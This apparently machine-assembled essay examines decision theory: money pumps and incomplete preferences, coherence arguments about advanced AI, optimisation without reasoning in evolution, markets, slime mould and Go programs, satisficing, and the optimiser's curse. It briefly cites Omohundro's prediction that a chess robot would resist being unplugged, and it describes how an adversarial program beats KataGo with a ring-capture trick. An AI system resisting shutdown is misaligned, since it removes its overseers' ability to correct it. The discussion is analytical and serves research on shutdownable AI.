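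This is a reasonable argument about what rationality requires, but the first premise is about what will happen to an agent. Even if the owner may rationally break her policy at the fourth offer, she may also rationally keep to it, since doing so never goes against her preferences. A designer could build a machine that always keeps to its policy, and no dealer could money-pump it. Gustafsson would need to show that advanced agents will ignore what they have turned down, not merely that they rationally may.

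His defence of completeness also matters for the other axioms, because he uses completeness to argue for transitivity, for independence in the form the theorem needs, and for continuity. The pumps against cyclic preferences and against the woman with the lottery ticket don't need it. Without completeness, money pumps still give a powerful agent reason to avoid some kinds of incoherence, but not to maximise expected utility.

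### Is the policy a preference in disguise?

Some of Thornley's critics think his policy concedes the argument. Once the owner has given up the egg for the album, she reliably chooses the album over the egg minus a dollar. An observer would naturally say that she prefers the album. If she has to form such preferences to avoid exploitation, her preferences may be complete after enough trades.

Thornley replies that it depends on what a preference is. If preferring one thing to another just means reliably choosing it, following the policy fills the gap. But we might also expect someone with a preference to shift probability towards the thing she prefers whenever she can. If the owner had a ticket with an even chance of either prize, she might not bother to improve her odds of getting the album. One critic suspected that a dealer could then pump her with lotteries between the prizes rather than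 the prizes themselves, and the question remained unsettled.

A simpler test is to offer a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar to someone with the same tastes who has never owned the egg. The policy does not apply to her, so she may take either. The owner's choice thus depends on what she has turned down before, which a ranking of eggs, albums and dollars cannot capture by itself.

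It also matters how quickly a money pump would force an agent to complete its preferences. If the agent had to settle only a few gaps when particular offers came up, most of its gaps might stay open for a long time, whereas completing all its preferences at once would leave none. Thornley cares about this difference because he hopes to use gaps in designing AI systems that people can shut down.

### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

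The second premise relies on the pressures of AI development. Developers will work hard to make their systems more capable, drop those that perform badly, and use AI to improve the rest. If falling for money pumps makes a system less capable, these pressures should make systems less likely to fall for them.

Companies also face strong pressure to make good decisions, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors are choosing where to build a factory. Alice prefers Turin, then Leeds, then Lyon. Bob prefers Leeds, then Lyon, then Turin. Carol prefers Lyon, then Turin, then Leeds. Each director's preferences are transitive, but a majority prefers Leeds to Lyon, Lyon to Turin, and Turin to Leeds. In principle, someone could keep charging the board a fee to switch from one city to the next around this cycle. In practice this seems to happen too rarely, or cost too little, to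 make companies give up voting.

A money pump does no harm unless someone operates it or circumstances happen to produce the same series of choices. The operator has to know the agent's preferences, control the right goods and want to exploit the agent. Most people who take advantage of others use easier methods. Fraudsters lie, employers use their bargaining power, and investors profit from knowing more about a company than the people selling its shares. An AI could satisfy all four axioms and still lose money in these ways.

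Coherence also takes effort. An agent often cannot work out the expected utility of every option, and acting as if it had may be just as hard. The effort of removing every inconsistency could go into something more useful, such as learning how financial markets work. An agent with a richer view of the world may find coherence harder, because it notices more differences and so has more preferences to keep consistent. Some researchers have found that many animals follow the axioms more closely than people do.

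An AI that designs its own successor might not want to remove the inconsistencies in its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences can't have all three of these, and it might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to exchange C for A, which the first AI would regard as paying to make things worse.

This leaves a weaker version of the second premise, that development will probably push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations that come up often and where mistakes have serious consequences. Yudkowsky grants in his Arbital introduction that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that a machine much cleverer than us might be incoherent only in ways that we could not detect, in which case we might do best to treat it as coherent. That would be sensible for someone playing chess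 against it, but less so for someone who knows how its developers trained it and can look for their mistakes.

### When everything counts as maximising

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion might be trivial. If outcomes can be whole histories, the traveller who paid three pence to end up with her original ticket also maximises a utility function. Perhaps she would pay more than three pence to hold an Amsterdam ticket at one o'clock, a Bangkok ticket at two and a Cardiff ticket at three. More generally, for anything an agent does, we can write down a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it does exactly that and 0 to every other history, and the agent maximises that function.

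The first premise, that some agents do not act like maximisers, is false if outcomes include whole histories. If outcomes include only tickets and money, the traveller does fail to maximise, but the argument then depends on the assumption that tickets and money are all she cares about. Similarly, no ranking of eggs, albums and dollars explains the egg owner's behaviour, but a ranking of histories can.

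Gustafsson limits the freedom to redescribe outcomes by counting two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, whether one could have kept the egg for free, so he treats "the egg minus a dollar" and "the egg minus a dollar, when she could have kept the dollar" as the same outcome. This principle restores the money pumps as arguments about rationality, but we can't use it to predict what an AI will care about, since training might produce a system with irrational concerns.

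The AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued that coherence arguments do not show that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Katja Grace (2021) disagrees in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, though she defends only a force in that direction, not a guarantee. By "goal-directed" she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Such a force does seem to act on systems that already care about money or finished work, because they lose these things when their choices go round in circles. But a system that cared only about performing a particular series of movements would lose nothing by performing it.

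A more formal approach is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* begins with a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. Suppose the program stores its answers as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. If someone changes the 5 to a 6, the table is visibly inconsistent, because 2 plus 3 is not 6. It may be possible to check an agent in a similar way if it stores estimates of the value of its possible positions. If only its final position matters and it still has moves to make, the value of its present position should equal the value of the best final position it can reach.

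*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2024) uses a setting in which the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state at each step, and utility depends only on the state at a fixed final time.

Suppose a warehouse robot can stay where it is or move to any of three loading bays every minute for ten minutes, and utility depends only on its final bay. If the robot always heads for bay 2, it maximises a utility function that ranks bay 2 highest. If it instead always stays where it started, it can be maximising utility only if all three bays have the same utility, because it could have reached the other two from any starting bay. A utility function that ranks all the bays equally fits every possible way of moving around the warehouse.

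A robot that circles from bay 1 to bay 2 to bay 3 and back to bay 1 gets the same result. The bay it ends in depends on where it starts, although it could always have reached the other two, so nobody can describe it as steering towards any particular bay. With this restriction, the claim that a system maximises a non-constant utility function can be false, and so it has predictive content.

But the restriction is also an assumption. The circling robot might be on a security patrol, where what matters is the route. A commenter under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* complained that people switch between two claims. The first, which is hard to deny, is that a system can be represented as maximising some utility function. The second is that the system maximises a function from a restricted set, such as the functions that depend only on resources. The second claim is much more alarming, but nobody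 has shown that it would be true of a superintelligent system.

To show this, we would need to know something about the system's goals. We might learn about them by studying how present training methods shape behaviour, or argue that successful systems tend to have simple goals. Omohundro's prediction that his chess robot would resist being unplugged came mostly from knowing the robot's goal, and the prediction would hold even if the robot's preferences had a few gaps.

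## Optimisation that succeeds without reasoning

A system can be powerful even if its preferences have gaps, and it may not need preferences or reasoning at all to get good results. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without planning them. Markets can allocate goods well even when the traders bid at random, and a slime mould with no brain finds short routes through mazes. Programs that beat the best human players at the board game Go can still lose to a trick that a person can learn.

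### Natural selection cannot step back

The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, compares a population of organisms to a machine that receives random mutations. A mutation spreads if the first organism to carry it leaves more offspring as a result, and otherwise it disappears. Mutations do not become more likely when they would be useful. Elster compares them to misprints in the second edition of a book. Breaking the typesetter's glasses will lead to more misprints, but each misprint will be no more likely to correct a factual error in the first edition.

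When a mutation spreads, it changes which later mutations would help. The population may eventually reach a point where every available mutation would do harm. This is a local maximum, like the top of a hill with a higher hill across the valley.

Natural selection cannot reject an improvement in order to keep a better one possible. Suppose a protein has form A, form B would be better, and form C would be better still. A single mutation can turn A into B or C, but no single mutation can turn B into C. If the mutation to B happens first, it spreads, and the protein can then no longer evolve into C.

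The process also cannot go through a worse form to reach a better one. Suppose instead that B is worse than A, C is better than both, and the only way from A to C is through B. Organisms with form B leave fewer offspring, so B does not spread and the population stays at A.

People can do both. Someone who invests part of her salary spends less this year to have more in ten years. A patent system slows the spread of each invention but encourages people to invent more.

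Elster deliberately simplifies the biology, for example by ignoring genetic drift, the random changes in how common a gene is, which can sometimes carry a small population across a valley. He accepts that populations do sometimes reach the highest peak, perhaps because a change in the environment makes an intermediate form useful for a while, but he argues that this happens by chance rather than through any general mechanism. With people, he thinks the failure to find the best option needs a special explanation. That seems too generous, since a salesman with twenty cities to visit cannot compare all his routes either.

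On this simplified account, selection increases reproductive success by keeping whatever helps at the time. It involves no reasoning and cannot respond to future consequences, such as B leading to C.

### Variants that beat one another in a circle

Selection does not always follow a consistent ranking either. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. The aggressive orange males take territory from blue males. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males away. Yellow males look like females, so they can mate unnoticed in the large territories of orange males. When one colour becomes common, the colour that beats it starts to spread, and the population can go round the cycle indefinitely.

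Yudkowsky does not count such cycles as optimisation, but a commenter under his post objected that a cycle need not be inconsistent. A prisoner whose jailer offers him a choice of food, water or a good book every few hours will not pick the same one each time, because he is less hungry after a meal.

The lizards' cycle has a similar explanation. A yellow male leaves more offspring when there are many orange males to deceive, so the colour that spreads at any moment is the one that does best in the current population. This ranks the colours within that population but does not rank whole populations, and after a full cycle the lizards are no better adapted than at the start. Selection can even drive a population to extinction, for instance if individuals that take more of a shared food supply leave more offspring until the food runs out.

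### When evolution favours the worse gamble

Some workers of the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus* seal their nest from the outside every evening and then die in the cold. It is natural to say they sacrifice themselves to protect their sisters. In a 2018 book, the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when biologists are entitled to talk this way.

In his review *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, Jonathan Birch says Okasha denies that natural selection is an agent or reliably maximises anything, except under restrictive assumptions. But Okasha thinks we can usefully treat an organism as an agent when its traits all seem to serve one purpose, such as its own reproduction and that of its relatives. He says the same of genes.

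Birch objects that the parts of a watch also serve one purpose, yet nobody explains a watch as an agent pursuing a goal. He thinks we can explain an organism this way because its behaviour is flexible. An animal that could behave in several ways faces something like a choice, and we can ask which option would serve its interests best. A gene does not face a choice in this sense, although imagining that it does can help biologists think about how genes spread.

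Many animals that seem irrational turn out to be consistent once we include the right things in their utility function. The ants' behaviour makes sense if we include the survival of their sisters. But Okasha also discusses behaviour that no utility function can make consistent, including a case from the economist Arthur Robson.

Suppose one type of organism has either 1 or 9 offspring, with equal chances, while another type has either 1 or 8. An organism that could choose between these odds would be irrational to choose the second. But suppose the number for the first type depends on the weather, so all of them have 9 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry year. For the second type, each organism's number is independent of the others'. In a large population, about half of the second type have 8 offspring and half have 1, so they average about 4.5 every year.

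If each generation lasts a year and the parents then die, one wet year and one dry year multiply the numbers of the two types by

- first type: 9 × 1 = 9
- second type: 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25

After five wet years and five dry ones, if nothing else limits their numbers, each original organism of the first type has 59,049 descendants, while each of the second type has about 3.4 million. The first type still has the higher expected number of descendants after ten years, about 9.8 million, but only because a rare run of wet years would produce an enormous population, and it has less than a one in five chance of being ahead.

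Selection therefore tends to favour a gene that makes its carriers take the worse gamble. Birch describes this as a conflict of interest between the gene and the organism. He compares the gene to an investor who fears a national crisis and persuades several companies to move abroad at their own expense.

Okasha shows in a model that the same pressure could lead a population to evolve preferences that violate the independence axiom, like those of the woman who took $1 million for certain but gambled when she might get nothing either way. Birch points out that only experiments could show whether this pressure has produced such preferences in real animals. Robson and Larry Samuelson have speculated that people worry more about epidemics and air crashes than about driving because risks beyond our control tend to affect everyone at once.

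### Traders who bid at random

Elster thinks societies have no general mechanism that does what selection does in biology. But particular institutions can produce good results that nobody worked out. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in a laboratory double auction with programs that made random offers. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices, and a trade takes place when a buyer's bid is at least as high as a seller's asking price.

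Each buyer had a value for the good, and each seller had a cost. In one version of the experiment, buyers could not bid above their value and sellers could not ask for less than their cost. Within those limits, the programs picked prices at random. They did not remember earlier trades or try to make a profit. In another version, the programs had no such limits.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total gain divided by the largest possible gain. With the limits in place, efficiency was close to 100 per cent. LiCalzi et al. (2011) describe this level as similar to what human subjects achieve.

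A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three people want a concert ticket and would pay at most £90, £70 and £40. Three others each have a ticket, and would accept no less than £20, £50 and £80. The total gain is greatest when the £90 and £70 buyers get the tickets of the £20 and £50 sellers:

(90 + 70) − (20 + 50) = £90

Buyers and sellers now meet in random pairs. The buyer names a random price between zero and her limit, the seller names one between his limit and £100, and they trade if her price is at least as high as his. The £90 buyer and the £20 seller, who have the most to gain, trade in 34 per cent of their meetings. The £40 buyer and the £20 seller trade in 6 per cent of theirs, and the £90 buyer and the £80 seller in 3 per cent. Some poor matches still happen, but good ones usually happen first. If the meetings continue until no more trades are possible, the average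 total gain is about £84, or 93 per cent of the maximum.

Without the limits, everyone names a price between zero and £100, and all three tickets eventually change hands. The £80 seller's ticket may go to the £40 buyer. The total gain is always

(90 + 70 + 40) − (20 + 50 + 80) = £50

which is only 56 per cent of the maximum. The rule against trading at a loss makes the difference, although it does not require anyone to compare ways of allocating the tickets.

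Gode and Sunder concluded that a market can be rational as a whole even if the individuals in it are irrational. But the traders in their experiment were rational in one respect, because they were bound by a rule against losses. LiCalzi et al. call this rule "individual rationality", since a trader who obeys it never accepts a deal that makes her worse off. The trader need not understand the rule, though. An auctioneer who knew the traders' limits could enforce it by rejecting any bid or asking price that broke it.

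### What the market's set-up explains

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, argued that Gode and Sunder's results depended on the set-up of their experiment. In theory, competition moves prices towards equilibrium, the price at which people want to buy as many goods as others want to sell. Random traders had seemed to produce such prices. Cliff and Bruten showed that the random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical, and that simple probability calculations predict the difference.

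Suppose ten sellers each have a ticket and would accept as little as £50, while only five buyers want one and each would pay up to £90. Competition between the sellers should push the price down to about £50. But random traders will settle on prices scattered between £50 and £90, so the average will be above £50.

The allocation is still perfect, because all five buyers get a ticket and each trade creates a gain of £40, however the buyer and seller divide it. Cliff and Bruten's objection therefore counts against the claim that random traders find the right price, but much less against the claim that they allocate goods well. Cliff and Bruten also designed traders that learn a little from experience, and these behaved much more like human traders.

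Individual traders may also have good reason not to bid at random. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman let a program learn by trial and error in markets where the other traders used simple strategies of this kind, and it found strategies that earned more. A market can therefore create nearly as much total gain as possible while most of its traders miss chances to profit.

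The total also counts only what people are willing and able to pay. If the £40 buyer is the singer's mother and has no more money, the best result by this measure leaves her without a ticket. We may think she has the strongest claim to one, but that cannot affect the auction's result.

### A cell that solves mazes

The yellow slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* spends much of its life as a single giant cell with millions of nuclei. *Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015) reviews what it can do. In the best-known experiment, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let each mould fill a maze and then put food in two places. After four hours, most of the moulds had connected the two pieces of food by the shortest path.

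The cell does not need to compare the paths. Its body is a network of veins that pump fluid back and forth. When a vein touches food, the pumping speeds up, and faster flow makes the vein thicker. Other veins shrink because they carry less fluid. Short connections thicken and long ones shrink until, in a simple maze, only the shortest is left.

Beekman and a colleague, Chris Reid, tried a harder maze in which only two of the more than 32,000 possible paths between the ends were the shortest. Compared with picking a path at random, finding one of these would score about 14 bits. The moulds quickly connected the food, but often by a longer path. The researchers then blocked some passages and opened another. This time the moulds were more likely to find a shortest path, probably because they had to build a new network and avoided the slime they had left on their earlier routes.

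The mould can also balance its diet. It grows best on food with twice as much protein as carbohydrate. When researchers offered it eleven foods, none of which was adequate alone, it spread over several of them in the right proportions.

According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the mould, it can make most choices between two options simply by moving towards what attracts it or away from what harms it. But its behaviour can also depend on past conditions. In one experiment, researchers made the air cold and dry for ten minutes, three times at regular intervals. The mould then slowed down when the next cold spell would have been due, even though the air was still warm.

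This is evidence that the mould responds to more than its present surroundings, but it doesn't show that the mould reasons about the weather. Beekman and Latty describe a possible mechanism in which changes in pressure open channels in the gel inside the cell. The channels take time to close, so the flow depends on what happened earlier.

### The effect of a third food

In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) tested whether the mould's choices were consistent. They found no cycles in its choices between pairs of foods, so it passed the test of transitivity.

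Latty and Beekman then tested whether adding a poor option would change the mould's choice between two better ones. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes the experiment. One food contained 3 per cent oatmeal and was in the dark, while the other contained 5 per cent but was under a bright light, which damages the mould. The moulds chose each about equally often. When Latty and Beekman added a third food, with only 1 per cent oatmeal and in the dark, few moulds chose it, but about 80 per cent now chose the 3 per cent food and about 20 per cent the 5 per cent food.

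If the mould gave each food a fixed value, and those values determined how often it chose one good food over the other, the poor food should not have changed that frequency. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and people, bees, hummingbirds and starlings also violate it. The requirement differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about lotteries.

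*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (2011) attributes the result to how the veins grow. Once one vein begins to thicken, it is hard for another to catch up, even if it leads to better food. Early differences matter more when there are three foods. The same process that finds short paths through mazes may therefore make the mould's choices inconsistent.

Individual *Temnothorax* ants choosing a new home are also influenced by an inferior option, but colonies are sometimes unaffected by it. Like the random traders, the ants can produce a more consistent result together than alone.

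An inconsistent choice can still be a good one. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed that an animal that gets food as fast as possible may violate transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because an option may soon disappear or a better one may return. Trimmer (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity* about the rule that adding an option should not change an existing preference.

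For example, a hiker who is running out of water might take a safe road instead of a shorter track over a hill. If she learns of a muddy spring beside the track, she may take the track, because the spring makes it less dangerous even though she doesn't plan to drink from it.

Something similar could be true of the mould if, in the wild, poor food is a sign of what the surrounding area is like. There is no evidence here that it is, and the growth of the veins explains the result without that assumption. The experiment shows that the mould can be good at finding food without the fixed values that the coherence account requires. It cannot by itself show that the mould is bad at finding food.

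### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, uses far more computation than a slime mould. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of their opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo uses a neural network to judge positions and a search to explore how the game might continue. Its developers trained it mostly on games it played against itself.

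In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. It leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then gradually surrounds the group and captures it. KataGo does not defend the group until it can no longer be saved.

More search helps KataGo resist the attack, but the attack could still win when KataGo made up to ten million visits per move. Each visit is roughly one step of exploring a possible continuation. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

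KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then retrained an earlier attacking program until it found a new version of the trick, which uses a larger, oblong ring. The retrained program won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo when KataGo made 65,536 visits per move. The original attack had won more often against a version without the extra training. The extra training had therefore made the weakness harder to exploit by 2024 but had not removed it.

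KataGo optimises its chance of winning and examines many alternatives before it moves, but it uses its network's evaluations to choose which continuations to search. If the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, even millions of visits may go to other parts of the board.

KataGo doesn't respond properly to the evidence, even though the stones that threaten the ring are visible on the board. A human expert who lost a ring this way would probably watch for it in the next game, but KataGo doesn't learn between games and will make the same mistake until someone retrains it.

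Whether this makes KataGo a badly designed program depends on its opponents. If dangerous rings are rare in ordinary games, even a bounded-optimal program might not check for them. The same program could lose most of its games against an opponent who always tries to build a ring. So KataGo's record against ordinary players is good evidence of how it will do against other ordinary players, but not of how it will do against someone who has searched for its mistakes.

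### Whether the reasoning lies elsewhere

All this success might still depend on reasoning outside these systems. Engineers designed KataGo, people write the rules of auctions, and natural selection shaped the slime mould. If so, strong optimisation would always be a sign of good reasoning, though not necessarily by the system that optimises.

KataGo fits this idea best. Its developers reasoned carefully when they chose its objective and training method, but they could not have worked out its moves, because it plays much better than they do. Their reasoning explains why KataGo became good at Go, but not why it chose a particular move. The developers also noticed the ring attack and retrained the program, so KataGo and its developers together respond to evidence that KataGo alone does not respond to. The thermostat likewise needed its designer to reverse its rule.

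The idea fits markets less well. Someone may have chosen the rule against trading at a loss because she expected it to work, but she could have written it without knowing what a ticket was worth to anyone or reasoning about who should get one. In the example with six people, none of them has to know the others' limits, so nobody has to be able to work out the best allocation.

If we look for a reasoner behind the slime mould's optimisation, we get back to natural selection, which does not reason. If we called selection a kind of reasoning, strong optimisation would always involve reasoning, but only because we had stretched the word to cover any process that keeps what works.

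A defender might instead say that selection and the slime mould together form an agent. This has some appeal under the causal test that Kenton and colleagues propose, because selection would probably have produced a mould that behaved differently if thickening the busiest veins had starved its ancestors. But an agent need not be rational, and selection can produce organisms that prefer a gamble on 1 or 8 offspring to a gamble on 1 or 9.

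Elster believes that natural selection must also have produced the human ability to wait, and to accept a loss for a later gain, though selection can do neither. On his account, selection explains why people can think ahead at all. That ability is enough to explain why a woman saves for her old age, and we don't need to suppose that selection favoured saving for a pension.

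## Reasons to stop short of the best-looking option

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a man selling his house who decides that $15,000 would be an acceptable price and sells to the first buyer who offers at least that much. The paper calls this price the seller's aspiration level. The seller is satisficing, as are the expert chess players who stop searching once they find a good enough move.

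An economist might object that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon agrees, but points out that the two offers may not arrive together. If the seller has to answer each buyer before he hears from the next, he must choose between $16,000 and whatever turns up later. The extra money may also matter much less to him once he has enough for what he needs.

Satisficing can also save a great deal of thought. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10^24 legal sequences for the next eight moves by each player, and a player who wants only a good move can ignore nearly all of them.

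The aspiration level tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce. A seller who gets no offer above $12,000 for three months will probably lower his price, though a more persistent seller might keep his price and look for more buyers.

The philosopher David Schmidtz describes satisficing as a rule for when to stop searching. In *Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz, 1992), a satisficer in a cafeteria takes the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough, while an optimiser keeps looking until she reaches the end of the counter or runs out of time. Schmidtz also reports that Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house before he started looking, and resolved to take the first house with at least 85 per cent of them. The first house he saw had 85 per cent, so he bought it, and he was still living there when Schmidtz wrote.

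A satisficer can set a high threshold, such as making a million by the age of thirty. Schmidtz defends satisficing on the grounds that people have many goals, and an evening spent looking at houses cannot be spent on the others. Settling for a good enough house can therefore help make one's life as a whole go as well as possible.

### When every offer costs something

One could reply to that defence that satisficing is just optimisation that takes into account the time, effort and money spent searching. A second example of a house sale shows why this reply is tempting.

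Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000, and waiting for each one costs the seller £2,000. On a scale that runs from 0 for the lowest offer to 1 for the highest, each look costs c = 0.02. If she already has an offer worth r, the next one has a 1 − r chance of beating it, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − r)/2 on average. So one more look brings an average gain of

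(1 − r) × (1 − r)/2 = (1 − r)²/2

She should keep looking while this is more than c. The gain equals the cost when

r = 1 − √(2c) = 1 − √0.04 = 0.8

so she should accept anything above £280,000. Other rules do worse on average:

| Lowest price she accepts | Offers she needs | Sale price | Left after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| £250,000 | 2 | £275,000 | £271,000 |
| £270,000 | 3.3 | £285,000 | £278,300 |
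| £280,000 | 5 | £290,000 | £280,000 |
| £290,000 | 10 | £295,000 | £275,000 |
| £295,000 | 20 | £297,500 | £257,500 |

Under the best rule, the seller's average price equals the lowest price she would accept. This follows from a general result in Simon's appendix that the lowest price she should accept on any day equals what she can expect to get if she does not sell that day, because she would lose by accepting less or refusing more.

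She maximised her expected receipts by refusing £265,000 and then taking the first offer above £280,000, though a neighbour who saw this would think she was satisficing. Perhaps all satisficers are maximising in the same way, including the woman who took the second of fourteen flats.

Schmidtz answers that the two kinds of seller stop for different reasons and need different information. The optimiser stops because the expected gain from waiting for another offer no longer covers the cost. The satisficer stops because the price is good enough, and he may have no idea what the next offer is likely to be. They can also act differently: if the cost of waiting fell to £500 an offer, the optimiser would raise her lowest price to £290,000, while a satisficer who had settled on £280,000 might well leave it there. Whether someone is optimising with costs included is therefore partly a question of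 fact, which an observer cannot settle by redescribing a single sale.

### Deciding how long to decide

The seller could calculate her rule only because she knew the range of offers, how likely each was and what waiting would cost. Simon's central point is that people usually don't know these things. He notes that the seller needs virtually complete information about the offers she can expect in every later period to set the best acceptance price.

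Careful calculation from wrong information can be worse than no calculation. If she believes that offers run from £200,000 to £400,000, the same reasoning leads her to hold out for about £372,000. Nobody will ever pay that much, so she will never sell unless she revises her belief.

In a 1953 draft of his paper, Simon put off the question of how to set an aspiration level rationally. The published version suggests that a seller who doesn't know the probabilities should start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust the price until he gets an offer he accepts, which he can do without calculating any probabilities.

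The seller with the wrong beliefs could instead pay for research into the local market, but she would have to decide how much to do. She can treat that decision as another search, with its own costs and its own chances of finding something useful, but then she has to decide how long to spend estimating those. Schmidtz gives the example of a shopper who looks for the exact moment at which comparing toothpaste brands stops being worthwhile. Finding that moment could take more trouble than the best toothpaste is worth.

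An optimiser might say she needs only a rough idea of when to stop. Schmidtz replies that this concedes his point, since she is now accepting a stopping rule that is good enough.

He is right that calculation can't justify every step of a deliberation, because each calculation is itself a step. That doesn't rule out a best stopping rule. Russell and Subramanian define bounded optimality as a property of a whole program, assessed from the outside, and the best program for a given seller may contain a simple price limit that she never calculated. We can still assess satisficers by how well their rules serve them, but we can't conclude that they arrived at those rules by optimising.

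### Turning down something better for free

The philosopher Michael Slote makes a much bolder claim. He imagines a house seller who accepts a satisfactory offer at once, although waiting a few days for a higher one would carry no cost or risk. The man wants a good price, not the best one, and he isn't anxious or averse to haggling. Slote thinks he may be perfectly rational.

Schmidtz tests this by removing the search. Suppose two buyers make firm offers at the same moment, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000. Both are satisfactory, and the seller prefers the larger. He cannot justify taking $200,000 by saying that it is satisfactory, because so is $210,000. Whatever makes the larger offer better to him is a reason to take it, and he has no reason to take the smaller one instead.

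Slote replies that rational people don't need a reason for every choice. A woman may take a blouse from her wardrobe without being able to say why she took that one. Schmidtz accepts the example but explains it differently. If she is late for her train, it makes sense to leave the choice to impulse. She hasn't judged one blouse clearly better for the day and then put on another.

Schmidtz also suspects that our sympathy for Slote's seller comes from real housing markets, where buyers disappear and refusing a good offer is risky. Readers who formed the intuition under those conditions may keep it even when told to assume there is no risk.

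Schmidtz's argument seems stronger than Slote's. Schmidtz allows that someone might value moderation for its own sake and choose the smaller sum for that reason. But then the smaller sum is not worse by that person's own standards, so the case no longer supports Slote.

### Why the best estimate disappoints

Schmidtz's seller knows exactly what each offer is worth, but people more often choose between estimates. An option can then look best partly because someone overestimated its value.

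Suppose a publisher can buy one of two manuscripts that would in fact earn the same profit. Her adviser is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each of them by £10,000, so on average he is right about both. She buys the one with the higher forecast. That forecast is too low only if both are, which happens one time in four. The other three times it is too high. On average she expects

(3/4 × £10,000) − (1/4 × £10,000) = £5,000

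more than she will get. If a single mistake about the market affects both forecasts equally, they are too high together or too low together, and the average error disappears.

James Smith and Robert Winkler, who study decision analysis, named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Let t be the option with the top estimate and b the one that is really best. Then

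V_t − μ_t ≥ V_t − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because no option is truly better than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than t's. If the estimates are right on average, the last difference averages zero, so the first difference must average zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out this proof, which does not depend on the shape of the error distribution.

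The size of the disappointment depends on the number of options. If the options are all equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the disappointment averages 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three options and 1.54 for ten. For thirty options it is about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they published a correction for an error in their simulation. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the buyer picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported.

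Researchers who recommend decisions face the same problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) sampled 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over the previous decade. All but two evaluated a recommended policy by estimating a model from data and using it to infer what the policy would have achieved. This tends to exaggerate the benefit, since the model's mistakes can make a policy look best.

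### Correcting the estimates

Now give the publisher ten manuscripts whose true values vary around an average of 0 with a variance of 1, and let the adviser's errors also have a variance of 1. Independent variances add, so his forecasts have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The top one averages

1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18

Half the variation in the forecasts comes from real differences and half from error, so on average half of the top forecast is error, and the manuscript is really worth about 1.09.

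A Bayesian correction takes this into account before she chooses. It combines each forecast with a prior, meaning what she would have expected of a manuscript before she read the forecast. If m is the average of the prior, s² the variance of true values and e² the variance of the errors, then for bell-shaped distributions

corrected value = m + s²/(s² + e²) × (forecast − m)

Here the correction halves every forecast, so 2.18 becomes 1.09. Choosing the highest figure no longer causes disappointment, because each corrected figure is the average true value of manuscripts with that original forecast. She chooses using only the forecasts, and the correction already accounts for all the information in them.

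She still picks the same manuscript, because halving every forecast leaves their order unchanged. The top one remains her best bet among the ten, since a random pick would be worth 0 on average. But the correction does change how much she should pay, and whether she should buy any of them. If a reliable author offers her a book that is sure to be worth 1.5, she should take that instead, because the top forecast of 2.18 falls to 1.09 when halved.

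Correcting the forecasts can change how the options rank when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose one manuscript has a forecast of 2 with an error variance of 1, and another has a forecast of 3 with an error variance of 9. The corrected values are 2 × 1/2 = 1 and 3 × 1/10 = 0.3, so she should buy the first manuscript even though its forecast is lower.

All this depends on having a sensible prior, and Ben-Haim asks where it should come from. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the options as a group. If the forecasts have a variance of about 2 and past books show that the adviser's errors have a variance of about 1, the true values probably have a variance of about 1 as well, though this is a rough guess with only ten manuscripts. She can also do without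 a prior by using one set of forecasts to choose a manuscript and a fresh, independent forecast to estimate its value.

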